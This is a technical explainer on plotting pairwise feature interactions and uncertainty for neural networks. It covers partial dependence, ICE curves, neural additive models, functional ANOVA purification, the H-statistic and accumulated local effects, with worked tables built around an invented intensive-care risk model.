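# Displaying Pairwise Interactions and Uncertainty in Neural Networks as Functions of the Input

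## Networks as functions, and what a plot of one can show

A neural network is a computer model made of many simple numerical units, joined by connections whose strengths, called weights, are set by fitting the model to data. The weights stay fixed after training, so the network is then a mathematical function that always gives the same number for the same inputs. People can plot parts of this function to check it before relying on it. A plot can show how the output changes as two inputs vary together, including any pairwise interaction, which is roughly the joint effect of the two inputs beyond their separate effects. A plot can also show how much to trust the output in different regions of the input space. Both kinds of plot are limited because a page has two dimensions and most networks have many more inputs than that.

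### Features, scores and probabilities

A feature is one input variable. As an invented example, a network $F(x_1, x_2, x_3)$ estimates whether a patient in intensive care will die. Its features are age ($x_1$), systolic blood pressure ($x_2$), and the P/F ratio ($x_3$), which measures how well oxygen passes from inhaled air into the blood.

The value of $F$ is a score, and it can be any real number. A fixed S-shaped curve, the sigmoid, turns the score into a probability:

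$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-F}}, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad F = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The score is usually called the log-odds because of the second form. A score of 0 means a risk of 50%, and a score of −3 means a risk of about 4.7%.

Statisticians had reasons to work with the score long before neural networks became common. In *Generalized Additive Models*, Hastie and Tibshirani (1986) built predictions by adding up one curve per feature. Such a sum can easily fall outside the 0 to 1 range of a probability, but log-odds can take any value. They also pointed out that a population's background risk affects the log-odds only as an added constant, which suits medical problems where the background risk is known and researchers want to find what modifies it.

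A plot's appearance depends on whether it shows the score, in log-odds, or the probability. Raising the score from −3 to −2 raises the risk by about 7 percentage points, while raising it from 0 to 1 raises the risk by about 23. So even if the effects of age and blood pressure add on the log-odds scale, a heatmap of probabilities will show blood pressure mattering more at some ages than at others. A reader who doesn't know which scale the colours represent can mistake the curvature of the sigmoid for something the network learned about patients. According to *Partial Dependence Plots*, in the documentation of the widely used Python library scikit-learn, the plotted quantity for classification is the score before conversion to a probability.

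### How much of a function fits on a page

A function of one numerical feature can be plotted as a curve, and a function of two as a contour plot, a heatmap or a surface in perspective. Friedman (2001), in *Greedy Function Approximation*, described these cases and added that a row of panels works when one of the features is categorical. Each of these plots shows every value of the function. According to Zhang and Apley (2023), in *Interpretable Architecture Neural Networks for Function Visualization*, a grid of panels still works fairly well for three features, but beyond three the number of panels becomes unmanageable. At 20 values per feature, a curve needs 20 evaluations of the network and a heatmap needs 400. A function of twenty features needs $20^{20}$, or about $10^{26}$, which is far too many to display.

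Doctors have used charts of risk functions for decades. The SCORE charts, which first appeared in 2003, give a person's risk of dying from cardiovascular disease within ten years as a function of age, sex, systolic blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking. *Predicting 10-Year Risk of Fatal Cardiovascular Disease in Germany* reports that the charts are based on data from 205,178 people in 12 European cohorts, with 7,934 cardiovascular deaths.

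A first display of the intensive-care network would be a line plot for each feature, with the feature's value (age, for example) along the bottom and the score up the side. In *Neural Additive Models*, Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020) trained a network on MIMIC-II, a public database of intensive-care records, and plotted each feature's contribution to predicted mortality. Risk rose with age, fastest above 80. For systolic blood pressure, risk was lowest near 120 and rose on either side, with small drops just past 175, 200 and 225. Agarwal and colleagues think doctors probably start more aggressive treatment at those round numbers. The network learned the drops from the mortality data without being given any treatment thresholds, and a table of overall accuracy would not have shown them.

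The next plot is a heatmap, with age on one axis, blood pressure on the other and colour for the score. It shows whether moving along the blood-pressure axis changes the colour in the same way at every age. In a plot of house prices in the scikit-learn documentation, the effect of one input clearly depends on the other. Where homes hold more than two people on average, the predicted price hardly depends on the age of the house, but where they hold fewer than two, it depends strongly on age. Two separate curves, one for occupancy and one for house age, could not show this.

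Finally, it would help to have a band around each curve, narrow where the data constrain it and wide where they do not, and some counterpart of the band for the heatmap. Drawing the heatmap also requires deciding how to treat the P/F ratio while age and blood pressure vary, a decision that was already implicit in the line plot.

### Fixing, averaging over or excluding the other features

The simplest way to handle a further feature, such as the P/F ratio, is to fix it at one value and draw the heatmap, which is then exact only for patients with that ratio. With many features there are too many combinations of values to try, but the cases in the data provide a sensible sample. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, drew one curve per case, varying a single feature and holding the others at that case's actual values. If the curves cross or fan out instead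 of running parallel, the feature does not act independently of the rest.

A partial dependence plot gives a tidier picture by averaging over the omitted features. Each cell of the heatmap shows the average prediction across all patients in the data, with age and blood pressure set to the cell's values and each patient's own P/F ratio left unchanged. The average is a good summary when the omitted features only raise or lower every cell by the same amount, but it can be badly wrong when they change the pattern across cells. Goldstein and colleagues simulated 1,000 cases in which the outcome fell with slope −5 in one feature when another feature was negative, and rose with slope +5 otherwise. They then fitted a model made of many small decision trees. The averaged curve was nearly flat, as though the feature had no effect, while the curves for individual cases formed two obvious groups, one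 rising and one falling. The problem isn't specific to trees, because both kinds of plot use only a model's predictions.

*Function Trees* (Friedman, 2024) describes another weakness of averaging. Averaging combines the chosen values with everything observed in the other features, so it can put weight on combinations that hardly ever occur. According to Friedman, this distorts the plot only if the omitted features are both correlated with the plotted ones and interact with them. It is not rare for medical data to meet both conditions.

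The remaining option is to build the network so that the other features cannot interfere. An additive model is a sum of separate functions of single features:

$$F(x_1, x_2, x_3) = \beta + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + f_3(x_3).$$

Here $\beta$ is a constant and $f_1$ is the whole contribution of age, whatever the blood pressure or P/F ratio. Three line plots therefore show the entire model. Agarwal and colleagues introduced the neural additive model, in which each $f_i$ is a separate small neural network and all of them are trained together. They shift each curve so that its average over the training data is zero, so a positive value means "above the baseline". The plots are "an *exact* description" of how the model computes its predictions, with no averaging involved. Adding a term $f_{12}(x_1, x_2)$ to the sum would make the heatmap of age and blood pressure part of the model in the same sense.

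A network with a restricted structure cannot represent whatever that structure leaves out, and how much accuracy it loses depends on the data. On MIMIC-II, Agarwal and colleagues measured an AUC (a score for how well a model ranks cases, with 1 as perfect) of 0.830 for the additive network and 0.832 for an unrestricted deep network, a difference well within the variation between test runs. On California house prices, the additive network's error was about 14% larger than the deep network's (0.562 against 0.492). A likely reason is that those data give location as latitude and longitude, and a separate curve for each cannot pick out a particular place.

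*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) systematically reviews studies that ran both kinds of model on real tabular data. Neural networks tended to do better on larger datasets and with more predictors, though their advantage narrowed over time, and additive models remained competitive on smaller datasets. Friedman warns that a model restricted to low-order terms can also mislead its readers when the true function has substantial higher-order terms. Plotting such a model exactly does not prevent this, because the plot shows the model's function, which differs from the true one.

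Zhang and Apley try to avoid the choice by compressing the other features into a single number, $h$, which a small network computes from every feature except $x_j$. They approximate the function as $g(x_j, h)$ and draw $g$ as a surface over $x_j$ and $h$. For a four-input physics formula for the displacement of a wave, the approximation reproduced 99.8% of the variance when $x_j$ was the amplitude, and clearly less when it was any other input. But $h$ has no units or everyday meaning, so understanding it requires analyzing it in turn, which they do one feature at a time.

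### Ensembles, posteriors and data support

A single trained network gives only one curve, so a band around it needs another source. The most common is an ensemble, in which several networks are trained on the same task with different random starting weights or different portions of the data, and all of their curves are drawn. Agarwal and colleagues plotted up to a hundred additive networks, each as a thin, half-transparent blue line. Where the lines overlap, the data largely determined the shape of the curve, and where they spread apart, the shape depends partly on chance in training.

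The Bayesian alternative treats the weights as uncertain. It starts with a probability distribution over weights that reflects no data (the prior), and multiplies the prior probability of each setting of the weights by how likely that setting makes the observed outcomes. Rescaling these products to total one gives the posterior distribution over the weights. Each draw from the posterior is a complete network with its own age curve, and a 95% band at age 70 contains 95% of the draws' values there. Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for networks of realistic size, so in practice every such band is approximate. An ensemble takes less computation and is often used instead, but its spread does not correspond to a stated probability. Both methods describe epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which function is right, and leave out the chance involved in whether a particular patient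 survives.

Data support is the region of input space in which real cases occur. Outside it, a network still returns a number, but no data constrain that number. Agarwal and colleagues shaded the background of each plot pink in proportion to the amount of data, and the ensemble's curves varied much more in the nearly white regions. The problem is worse in two dimensions, where shading each axis separately is not enough. A hospital may have many patients aged 20 and many with a systolic pressure of 190 but almost no 20-year-olds with that pressure, and the heatmap will still colour that corner as brightly as any other.

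A curve can be wrong even where data are plentiful and the uncertainty band is narrow. In the P/F curve from MIMIC-II, risk drops suddenly at 332. Most patients in the database never had the ratio measured, and whoever prepared the data filled the gaps with the mean, 332. Doctors often skip the measurement for patients whose lungs seem fine, so the drop reflects healthy patients with a filled-in value. The data are densest at 332, so every member of an ensemble would presumably learn the same drop, and the band around it would be narrow.

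### Saliency maps and loss plots

Two other kinds of picture look similar but show different things. One is the saliency map, which starts from a single input, typically a photograph, and colours each pixel by how strongly a small change to it would change the network's output. Its axes are positions in that photograph. For the intensive-care network, the equivalent would be three numbers for one patient, whereas the heatmap covers every combination of age and blood pressure. In *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions*, Kishimoto, Yamanishi and colleagues (2026) prefer additive networks partly because maps of important image regions do not explain a model's global behaviour.

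A loss plot shows the training error, the quantity that training is meant to reduce, as a function of the network's weights. Each point on the plot represents a whole network, so the trained network is a single point. Such a plot can help explain why training went well or badly, but it doesn't show how risk changes with age.

### From additive models to neural additive models

Hastie and Tibshirani turned to additive models because of the curse of dimensionality. One can estimate a curve by averaging the outcomes of nearby cases, but with many features, few cases have near neighbours, so the average has to include distant ones and is no longer local. Adding up one-feature curves avoids the problem. One of their examples had three features, as the intensive-care network does. They modelled the five-year survival of 306 breast cancer patients at a Chicago hospital from age, year of operation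 and number of affected lymph nodes. Other statisticians had already fitted the same data with a formula that included the product of age and year, a pairwise interaction that three one-feature curves cannot show.

William Potts proposed a neural version, generalized additive neural networks, in 1999. These usually had only one to five hidden units per feature, because a person had to inspect plots to decide when to add or remove a unit. *Visualizing the Function Computed by a Feedforward Neural Network* (Plate, Bert and colleagues, 2000) instead plotted an unrestricted network that modelled how smoking and drinking affect the risk of lung cancer.

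*Greedy Function Approximation* introduced partial dependence plots in 2001. Friedman developed them for boosted trees and said they would also work for neural networks or any other black box. In one example, he predicted the titanium content of 13,317 garnets. The two-feature surface for gallium and zirconium showed that each had little effect when the other was at its lowest, and more effect as the other rose. He wrote that a collection of such plots can seldom depict a whole model, though it often gives useful clues.

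Neural additive models, posted in 2020 and published in 2021, brought the additive structure to modern deep learning. Agarwal and colleagues left out pairs of features to keep the paper focused, although additive models made of boosted trees had included pairs since 2013. Later neural versions include them and draw each pair as a heatmap. There are $D(D-1)/2$ possible pairs for $D$ features, and Kishimoto and colleagues found that networks with a term for every pair ran out of memory beyond about a hundred features. The most recent of these designs are the bivariate additive models of *BAM* (2026).

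## What a pairwise interaction is

Two features interact if the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other. In the intensive-care network, age and blood pressure interact if raising a patient's blood pressure by 20 points changes the score by different amounts at age 40 and age 80. Friedman starts from this definition. It can be made exact by checking whether the function splits into a sum, comparing its values at four points, or using a standard decomposition called the functional ANOVA. For a function of two features, all three give the same answer about whether there is an interaction. Only the functional ANOVA gives a surface to draw, and that surface depends on both the data and the network.

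### Sums, corners and derivatives

A function $F(x_1, x_2)$ has no interaction if it equals $g(x_1) + h(x_2)$ for some functions $g$ and $h$. With more features, $g$ may depend on every feature except $x_2$, and $h$ on every feature except $x_1$. For example, in $x_1x_3 + x_2x_3$, $x_1$ and $x_2$ both interact with $x_3$ but not with each other.

Nobody can try every possible $g$ and $h$, but four evaluations of the network can be enough to show that none will work. Take two ages, $a$ and $a'$, and two blood pressures, $b$ and $b'$, keep the other features fixed, and compute the four-corner difference:

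$$D = \big[F(a',b') - F(a,b')\big] - \big[F(a',b) - F(a,b)\big].$$

Each bracket is the effect of the change in age at one of the two blood pressures. If $F$ is a sum, both brackets equal $g(a') - g(a)$ and $D$ is zero. Conversely, if $D$ is zero for every choice of corners, then $F(a',b') = F(a',b) + F(a,b') - F(a,b)$. With $a$ and $b$ held fixed, the right-hand side is a function of $a'$ plus a function of $b'$, so $F$ is a sum.

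For a smooth function, dividing $D$ by the area of the rectangle and shrinking the rectangle gives the mixed second derivative, $\partial^2 F / \partial x_1 \partial x_2$. Friedman's condition for an interaction is that the square of this derivative, averaged over the data, is above zero. Some methods for ranking pairs also rely on the derivative, but it fails for the many networks built from ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, give the example $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$. Its graph is flat on one side of a diagonal line and a tilted plane on the other, so the mixed derivative is zero wherever it exists. But when each input takes the values −1 and 1, the function's values at the four corners are 2, 0, 0 and 0, so $D$ is 2.

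Interactions in neural networks typically arise as they do in this example. According to *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* (2017), they form at hidden units that combine several features and apply a non-linear function, and later layers carry them to the output.

### The functional ANOVA

To draw an interaction, one needs to separate it from the main effects:

$$F(x_1, x_2) = f_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + f_{12}(x_1, x_2).$$

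There are infinitely many ways to split $F$ into these terms. Agrawal and Broderick (2021) note in *The SKIM-FA Kernel* that adding 5 to $f_2$ and subtracting 5 from $f_{12}$ leaves $F$ unchanged. Any function of $x_1$ alone or $x_2$ alone can be moved between a main effect and $f_{12}$ in the same way, so the heatmap of $f_{12}$ can look very different for the same $F$. Ordinary regression formulas have this problem too. The function $x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$ seems to have two main effects and an interaction, but it equals $(x_1+1)(x_2+1) - 1$, which seems to have only an interaction.

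The functional ANOVA (short for analysis of variance) makes the choice unique by requiring certain averages to be zero:

$$E[f_1] = E[f_2] = 0, \qquad E[f_{12} \mid x_1] = 0 \ \text{ for every } x_1, \qquad E[f_{12} \mid x_2] = 0 \ \text{ for every } x_2.$$

Here $E$ is an average over the data distribution, and the bar means "among cases with this value". In a plot, each main-effect curve averages zero, as does every row and column of the heatmap when each cell is weighted by how often it occurs. The heatmap therefore contains nothing that a curve in one feature could express.

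Wassily Hoeffding introduced the decomposition in 1948 for independent features, and Charles Stone and Giles Hooker later extended it to dependent ones. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) gives the current theory. If the features are independent, the constant $f_0$ is the average of $F$, $f_1(x_1)$ is the result of subtracting $f_0$ from the average of $F$ at that value of $x_1$, and $f_{12}$ is whatever remains. The variance of $F$ is then the sum of the variances of the terms.

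The product $F = x_1x_2$ is a simple example, with both features independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Its average is $1/4$. At a given $x_1$ the average is $x_1/2$, so the main effect is $x_1/2 - 1/4$, and $x_2$ works the same way:

$$x_1x_2 = \tfrac14 + \tfrac12\big(x_1 - \tfrac12\big) + \tfrac12\big(x_2 - \tfrac12\big) + \big(x_1 - \tfrac12\big)\big(x_2 - \tfrac12\big).$$

A uniform feature has variance $1/12$, so each main effect has variance $1/48$ and the interaction has variance $1/144$. The total is $7/144$, so the interaction accounts for only one seventh of the variance of $x_1x_2$, a function many people would think of as pure interaction. A heatmap of $x_1x_2$ is bright in one corner and dark along two edges, while a heatmap of the interaction shows a saddle, with $+1/4$ in two opposite corners and $-1/4$ in the other two.

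For a function of two features, $f_{12}$ is zero exactly when the function is a sum of one function of each feature. With more features, a pair term can also be zero because the joint effect averages to zero over the other features. For example, if the function is $x_1x_2x_3$ and the features are independent with mean zero, the mixed derivative with respect to $x_1$ and $x_2$ is $x_3$, but the pair term is zero and the whole effect is a three-way interaction.

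### AND, OR and misleading heatmaps

*Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2020) shows how badly a raw interaction heatmap can mislead, using two features that are each 0 or 1. AND is 1 only when both features are 1, and OR is 1 when at least one of them is, so they look like different kinds of interaction. The table gives the values of AND and OR, along with their functional ANOVA pair terms when all four combinations of the features are equally common.

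| $x_1, x_2$ | AND | OR | Interaction in AND | Interaction in OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | −0.25 |

The interactions in AND and OR are the same checkerboard, equal in size and opposite in sign. The pattern is a centred version of XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the features is 1. AND and OR have identical main effects, and their constants are 0.25 for AND and 0.75 for OR. Since AND also equals $x_1 + x_2$ minus OR, one model could store AND as an AND table with no main effects, and another could store it as a negative OR table with two main effects. The two models would make the same predictions but have very different heatmaps.

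Lengerich and colleagues think this confusion affected an earlier experiment. In 2016, Wright, Ziegler and König tested whether random forests, which are averages of many decision trees, can find interactions between genetic variants. They simulated data under several schemes, and the results looked discouraging. But when Lengerich and colleagues rewrote the schemes in functional ANOVA form, the interaction was the same size in every scheme that had one. The main effects differed, and were three times as large in the scheme called "synergistic" as in the one called "interaction only". On this reading, the forests could find interactions, but found them more readily when the features also had strong main effects.

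### Purification on a small table

Purification turns an arbitrary set of terms into the functional ANOVA without changing any prediction. The algorithm of Lengerich and colleagues works on models whose terms are tables, such as additive models made of small decision trees. It subtracts each row's weighted average from the pair table and adds it to the main effect of the row feature, then does the same for columns, and repeats until all the row and column averages are zero. Then it centres the main effects by moving their averages into the constant. Predictions stay the same because every amount subtracted from one term is added to another.

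Suppose a model's pair term adds 1 to the log-odds of death for older patients with high blood pressure and nothing for anyone else, and that the four combinations of age (older or younger) and blood pressure (high or not) are equally common.

| Step | Younger, normal | Younger, high | Older, normal | Older, high | What moves to a main effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pair term | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |
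| Subtract the average for each age | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | Age: 0 and 0.5 |
| Subtract the average for each pressure | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 | Pressure: −0.25 and 0.25 |

Every row and column now averages zero. The age effect still averages 0.25, so the algorithm moves 0.25 into the constant and leaves −0.25 for younger patients and 0.25 for older ones. This is the decomposition of AND given above.

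A neural network's pair term is a continuous surface, but Lengerich and colleagues point out that one can approximate any function by a piecewise-constant one before purifying it. Purification is linear, so purifying each member of an ensemble and then averaging gives the same surface as averaging the members and then purifying the result.

When all cells have equal weight, a single pass over the rows and columns is enough. For other weights, Lengerich and colleagues state a theorem that each iteration at least halves the remaining averages. Convergence is slower than that when the features are strongly correlated. Suppose 45% of patients are younger with normal pressure, 45% are older with high pressure, and the other two groups make up 5% each. After the age averages are first subtracted, the pressure averages are −0.09 and 0.09. Subtracting those leaves age averages of 0.072 and −0.072,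 and each further step removes only a fifth of what is left. The algorithm still converges, but it needs about twenty more steps to bring the averages below 0.001. In the simulations of Lengerich and colleagues, which used random weights, the first iteration moved almost everything.

### House prices and risk scores

Purification can change what people conclude from models of real data. Lengerich and colleagues trained boosted trees on 1990 census data to predict the median house price in each California district. In the raw heatmap of latitude and longitude, the most expensive homes appeared to be in the Pacific Ocean. Purification removed this error, and the map then showed the influence of the Los Angeles and San Francisco areas.

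*Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm* (Bénard, 2025) finds, on the same data, that prices are lower in the north and east of the state. This suggests why the ocean looked expensive. A raw pair term that includes part of the rise in prices toward the west and part of the rise toward the south will be highest in the south-west corner of the map, where there is only water. Bénard also measured how much purification matters here. The variance of the latitude–longitude interaction was 16% of the variance of the model's output in the decomposition produced by TreeSHAP, a popular explanation method, but 4% in an estimate of the functional ANOVA.

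Another example is COMPAS, a commercial system that US courts have used in bail decisions to score how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Lengerich and colleagues trained additive models to imitate its scores, using records from Broward County, Florida, that the news organization ProPublica released in 2016. Before purification, many of the main effects in a boosted-tree model had the opposite sign from those in other additive models. After purification, the boosted trees mostly agreed with the others. An auditor who read the raw terms could therefore have concluded that a feature lowers the score when it actually raises it. The sizes of the effects also depended on the weights used for purification, and the paper is inconsistent about whether the weights ever changed a sign.

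### The output scale

The product $x_1x_2$ has an interaction, but its logarithm does not, because $\log(x_1x_2) = \log x_1 + \log x_2$. The definition of an interaction concerns sums, and the logarithm turns the product into one. Lengerich and colleagues call this a classic puzzle, since the logarithm only relabels the outputs without changing their order. They checked the result by purifying mixtures of the form $(1-\lambda)\log(x_1x_2) + \lambda x_1x_2$. The interaction disappeared at $\lambda = 0$. For $\lambda > 0$, it kept the same saddle shape and grew with $\lambda$.

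So both the existence and the direction of an interaction can depend on the units of the output. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* gives the four-corner comparison for risks, risk ratios and odds ratios. As an invented example, suppose the risk of death is 10% for patients with neither of two conditions, 20% with the first, 30% with the second and 45% with both. On the probability scale, $D$ is 45 − 20 − 30 + 10, or +5 percentage points, so the two conditions together raise the risk by more than the sum of their separate effects. On the log-odds scale, $D$ is about −0.16, so together they raise the log-odds by less than the sum of their separate effects. A network that reproduced these four risks exactly would show interactions of opposite sign in its probability and log-odds heatmaps.

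Some interactions remain under any change of scale that preserves the order of the outputs. If a drug helps patients with one gene variant and harms those with another, its effects on the two groups will still be opposite after any such change. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests* makes this point about interactions between genes and environments. An interaction that reverses the direction of an effect is therefore stronger evidence of something real than one that only changes its size. When the right scale is unclear, *A shape-constrained regression and wild bootstrap framework for reproducible drug synergy testing* recommends reporting results on two or more scales, with log-odds as the default for outcomes between 0 and 1.

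### The data distribution

The zero-mean conditions depend on averages over the data, so the same function has different interaction surfaces in different populations. In the table of older and younger patients, equal weights gave interaction values of 0.25 and −0.25. With 45% of patients in each of the two common groups and 5% in each of the two rare ones, purification gives 0.05 for the common groups and −0.45 for the rare ones. The interaction's share of the variance falls from one third to one eleventh, because age now partly predicts blood pressure and the main effects can explain more of the variance.

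In *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models*, Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) derive an exact formula for the decomposition when features take a limited number of values. The formula is built from terms that divide by how often each combination of values occurs. In a two-by-two table, the size of the interaction in a cell is therefore inversely proportional to the cell's frequency. If colour shows the size of the interaction, the strongest colours fall on the rarest combinations, which usually have the least data to support them.

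Bénard works out a continuous case, the product $x_1x_2$ of two normally distributed features with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$. With no correlation, the product is all interaction. Otherwise each feature has a U-shaped main effect,

$$f_1(x_1) = \frac{\rho}{1+\rho^2}\,(x_1^2 - 1),$$

and the interaction shrinks to compensate. The reason is that when $x_1$ is far from zero and the correlation is positive, $x_2$ is probably on the same side of zero, so $x_1$ alone gives some idea of the product.

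Lengerich and colleagues also found this effect in medical models. On MIMIC-III, a later version of the intensive-care database, the risk curve for blood urea nitrogen changed with the choice of weights, most clearly near a value of 50. Blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, took part in many interactions, so purification moved a lot from them into its curve. The curve for age barely changed in the additive model whose main effects they had fitted first.

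Uniqueness also requires that the data cover the whole input space. Ferrere and colleagues give an example with two features that are 0 or 1 and never both 1. Only three combinations occur, and a constant and two main effects can match any three values, so we cannot tell from the data whether there is an interaction. If the two features are always equal, even the main effects are arbitrary, because we can credit the whole effect to either feature. For continuous features, the usual condition is that the probability density stays above some positive number throughout a box. Real data often break this condition. For example, a box of latitudes and longitudes around California includes ocean, where there are no data.

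### Interaction and correlation

An interaction is a property of the function, unlike a correlation, which is a property of the data. Features can be strongly correlated in a purely additive model, which has no interactions, and they can be independent in XOR, where neither feature predicts the output without the other. König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024), in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, point out that common importance scores mix the two, and propose splitting a score into the feature's own contribution, the part from interactions and the part from dependencies.

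Plots can mix them too, if someone applies the simple formulas for independent features to correlated ones. *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (2016) gives an example based on the additive function $\beta_1x_1 + \beta_2x_2$. With $\beta_1 = \beta_2 = 1$ and a correlation of 0.5, the formulas produce main effects of $1.5x_1$ and $1.5x_2$ and a pair term of $-0.5x_1 - 0.5x_2$. Each main effect includes part of the other feature's effect, and the pair term subtracts the part counted twice. A heatmap of that term would show an interaction that does not exist. The full zero-mean conditions avoid this error because they always give a pair term of zero for an additive function.

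### Whether any decomposition is privileged

One objection is that the functional ANOVA is only one convention among many. Bénard acknowledges that the same model has numerous decompositions, which lead to different interpretations. The functional ANOVA itself has more than one version in current use. Lengerich and colleagues weight each cell by how often that combination occurs, while *Bayesian Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA model* (2025) averages over each feature separately, as though the features were independent. For the patients above, whose age and blood pressure are correlated, the second version gives 0.25 and −0.25 rather than 0.05 and −0.45, because half the patients are older and half have high blood pressure. Two hospitals could also publish different heatmaps of the same network if they run it on different patients. *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences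 in Outcomes Between Populations* (2025) warns that such decompositions can mislead people who use them to explain why outcomes differ between groups.

People usually defend the functional ANOVA on the grounds that it assigns as much as possible to the simplest terms, which are the easiest to read, and leaves in the heatmap only what no curve could show. The analyst must still choose a distribution. Lengerich and colleagues argue that the true data distribution is the correct one, but concede that it is seldom known, and they compare three simple estimates of it. According to *Functional ANOVA with Multiple Distributions* (2018), an analyst who can assign a probability to each candidate distribution gets a single decomposition. Anyone who publishes an interaction surface should therefore state the distribution and output scale they used.

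Once the scale is fixed, the four-corner difference does not depend on the distribution. The equally weighted table gives 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25, and the correlated one gives 0.05 + 0.45 + 0.45 + 0.05. Both sums equal 1, the same difference as in the raw pair term. This holds for any model without three-way or higher interactions, because its surfaces under different distributions differ only by functions of one feature, which cancel. So a reader can compare four cells of such a model's heatmap without knowing how it was purified.

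## Interaction surfaces computed from an unrestricted network

An unrestricted network has no separate term $f_{12}$ for a pair of features such as age and blood pressure, so their interaction surface has to be calculated from the network's predictions. The usual methods are slices, partial dependence and accumulated local effects. Each evaluates the network at a different set of inputs, and when features are correlated, the methods can produce very different surfaces for the same network.

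### Slices and individual curves

A slice, as described earlier, holds every other feature at one value. For patient $i$, whose P/F ratio is $x_{i3}$, it is

$$S_i(x_1, x_2) = F(x_1, x_2, x_{i3}).$$

To draw the surface for a patient, one replaces the age and blood pressure in the patient's record with each pair of values from a grid and colours the corresponding cell by the network's output. The surface shows the joint effect of age and blood pressure, which includes both main effects and any interaction.

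The one-feature version is the individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve described earlier, drawn once for each case. Curves that start at different heights are hard to compare, so Goldstein and colleagues also draw centred curves, which all start from the same point, and derivative curves, which show the slope. The centred curves coincide if age does not interact with any other feature, but when they fan out, the plot does not show which feature age interacts with.

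### Two-way partial dependence

Two-way partial dependence is the average of the slices over all $n$ patients:

$$PD_{12}(x_1, x_2) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F(x_1, x_2, x_{i3}).$$

With $K$ values per feature, this takes $K^2 n$ evaluations of the network. The surface again shows the joint effect. To isolate the interaction, one centres the surface and the two one-feature partial dependence curves so that each averages zero over the data, then subtracts the curves from the surface.

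Averaging can hide an interaction here too. In $x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$, with $x_3$ independent and equally likely to be 1 or −1, the slices at $x_3 = 1$ and $x_3 = -1$ contain opposite saddles. These cancel in the average, leaving the plane $x_1 + x_2$. Drawing a few slices beside the average would reveal the interaction.

### The H-statistic

Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, turned the subtraction into a score. Using centred partial dependence functions, they define

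$$H_{12}^2 = \frac{\sum_i \big[PD_{12}(x_{i1}, x_{i2}) - PD_1(x_{i1}) - PD_2(x_{i2})\big]^2}{\sum_i PD_{12}(x_{i1}, x_{i2})^2}.$$

This is the share of the joint surface's variance that the two separate curves do not capture. For $x_1x_2$ with independent features uniform between 0 and 1, it is 1/7, the same share as in the functional ANOVA. It is zero for a pair that does not interact, but it can also be zero for a pair that does, as the cancelling saddles show.

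Because $H^2$ is a share, a pair of features that barely affects the output can still score highly. To find influential interactions, Friedman and Popescu suggest dividing by the variance of the whole model's output instead. A model fitted to a finite sample will also show some interaction by chance. To find out how much, they fit a model without interactions, shuffle its errors among the cases to create artificial outcomes, refit the full model to those outcomes and compute the statistic again. Repeating this many times gives the range of values to expect when no interaction exists.

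When two features $x_1$ and $x_2$ are nearly equal and the true function is $x_1^2$, a model that has learned $x_1x_2$ instead will predict almost as well. Its $H^2$ will be positive although the true function has no interaction. Friedman and Popescu warn that even a highly accurate model can contain such spurious interactions.

### Accumulated local effects

*Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) introduced accumulated local effects (ALE), which add up small changes in a model's output measured near real cases. For a single feature such as age, the analyst divides the range into intervals that contain equal numbers of patients. The analyst then runs each patient's record through the network twice, with age set to the upper and lower ends of that patient's interval and everything else unchanged. The average difference in output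 within each interval is the local effect, and the running total of these averages, starting from the youngest interval, is the ALE curve.

For a pair, the intervals of the two features form a grid of cells. Within cell $(k,m)$, the analyst computes the four-corner difference $D_{km}$ across the cell's corners for each of the $n_{km}$ patients in it, using that patient's own P/F ratio. The averages then accumulate from the lowest corner of the grid:

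$$\bar D_{km} = \frac{1}{n_{km}}\sum_{i \,\in\, (k,m)} D_{km}(x_{i3}), \qquad G(k,m) = \sum_{k' \le k}\ \sum_{m' \le m} \bar D_{k'm'}.$$

$G$ still contains main effects, which depend on where the accumulation started. The last steps compute the one-feature ALE curves of $G$, subtract them from $G$, and then subtract the average of what remains. The invented example below has two age intervals, two pressure intervals and equal numbers of patients in the four cells. From the second row on, the values refer to the upper corner of each cell.

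| Step | Younger, lower | Younger, higher | Older, lower | Older, higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average four-corner difference | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Accumulated surface $G$ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Subtract main effects | −0.25 | −0.45 | −0.45 | −0.25 |
| Subtract the average | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

The main effect of age in $G$ is 0.15 for the younger interval, the average of 0.1 and 0.2. Moving to the older interval raises $G$ by 0.2 at lower pressure and 0.6 at higher pressure, so the age effect rises by their average, 0.4, to 0.55. The same calculation gives 0.2 and 0.5 for pressure. The final values have a four-corner difference of 0.4, the same as the network's in the cell for older patients with higher pressure.

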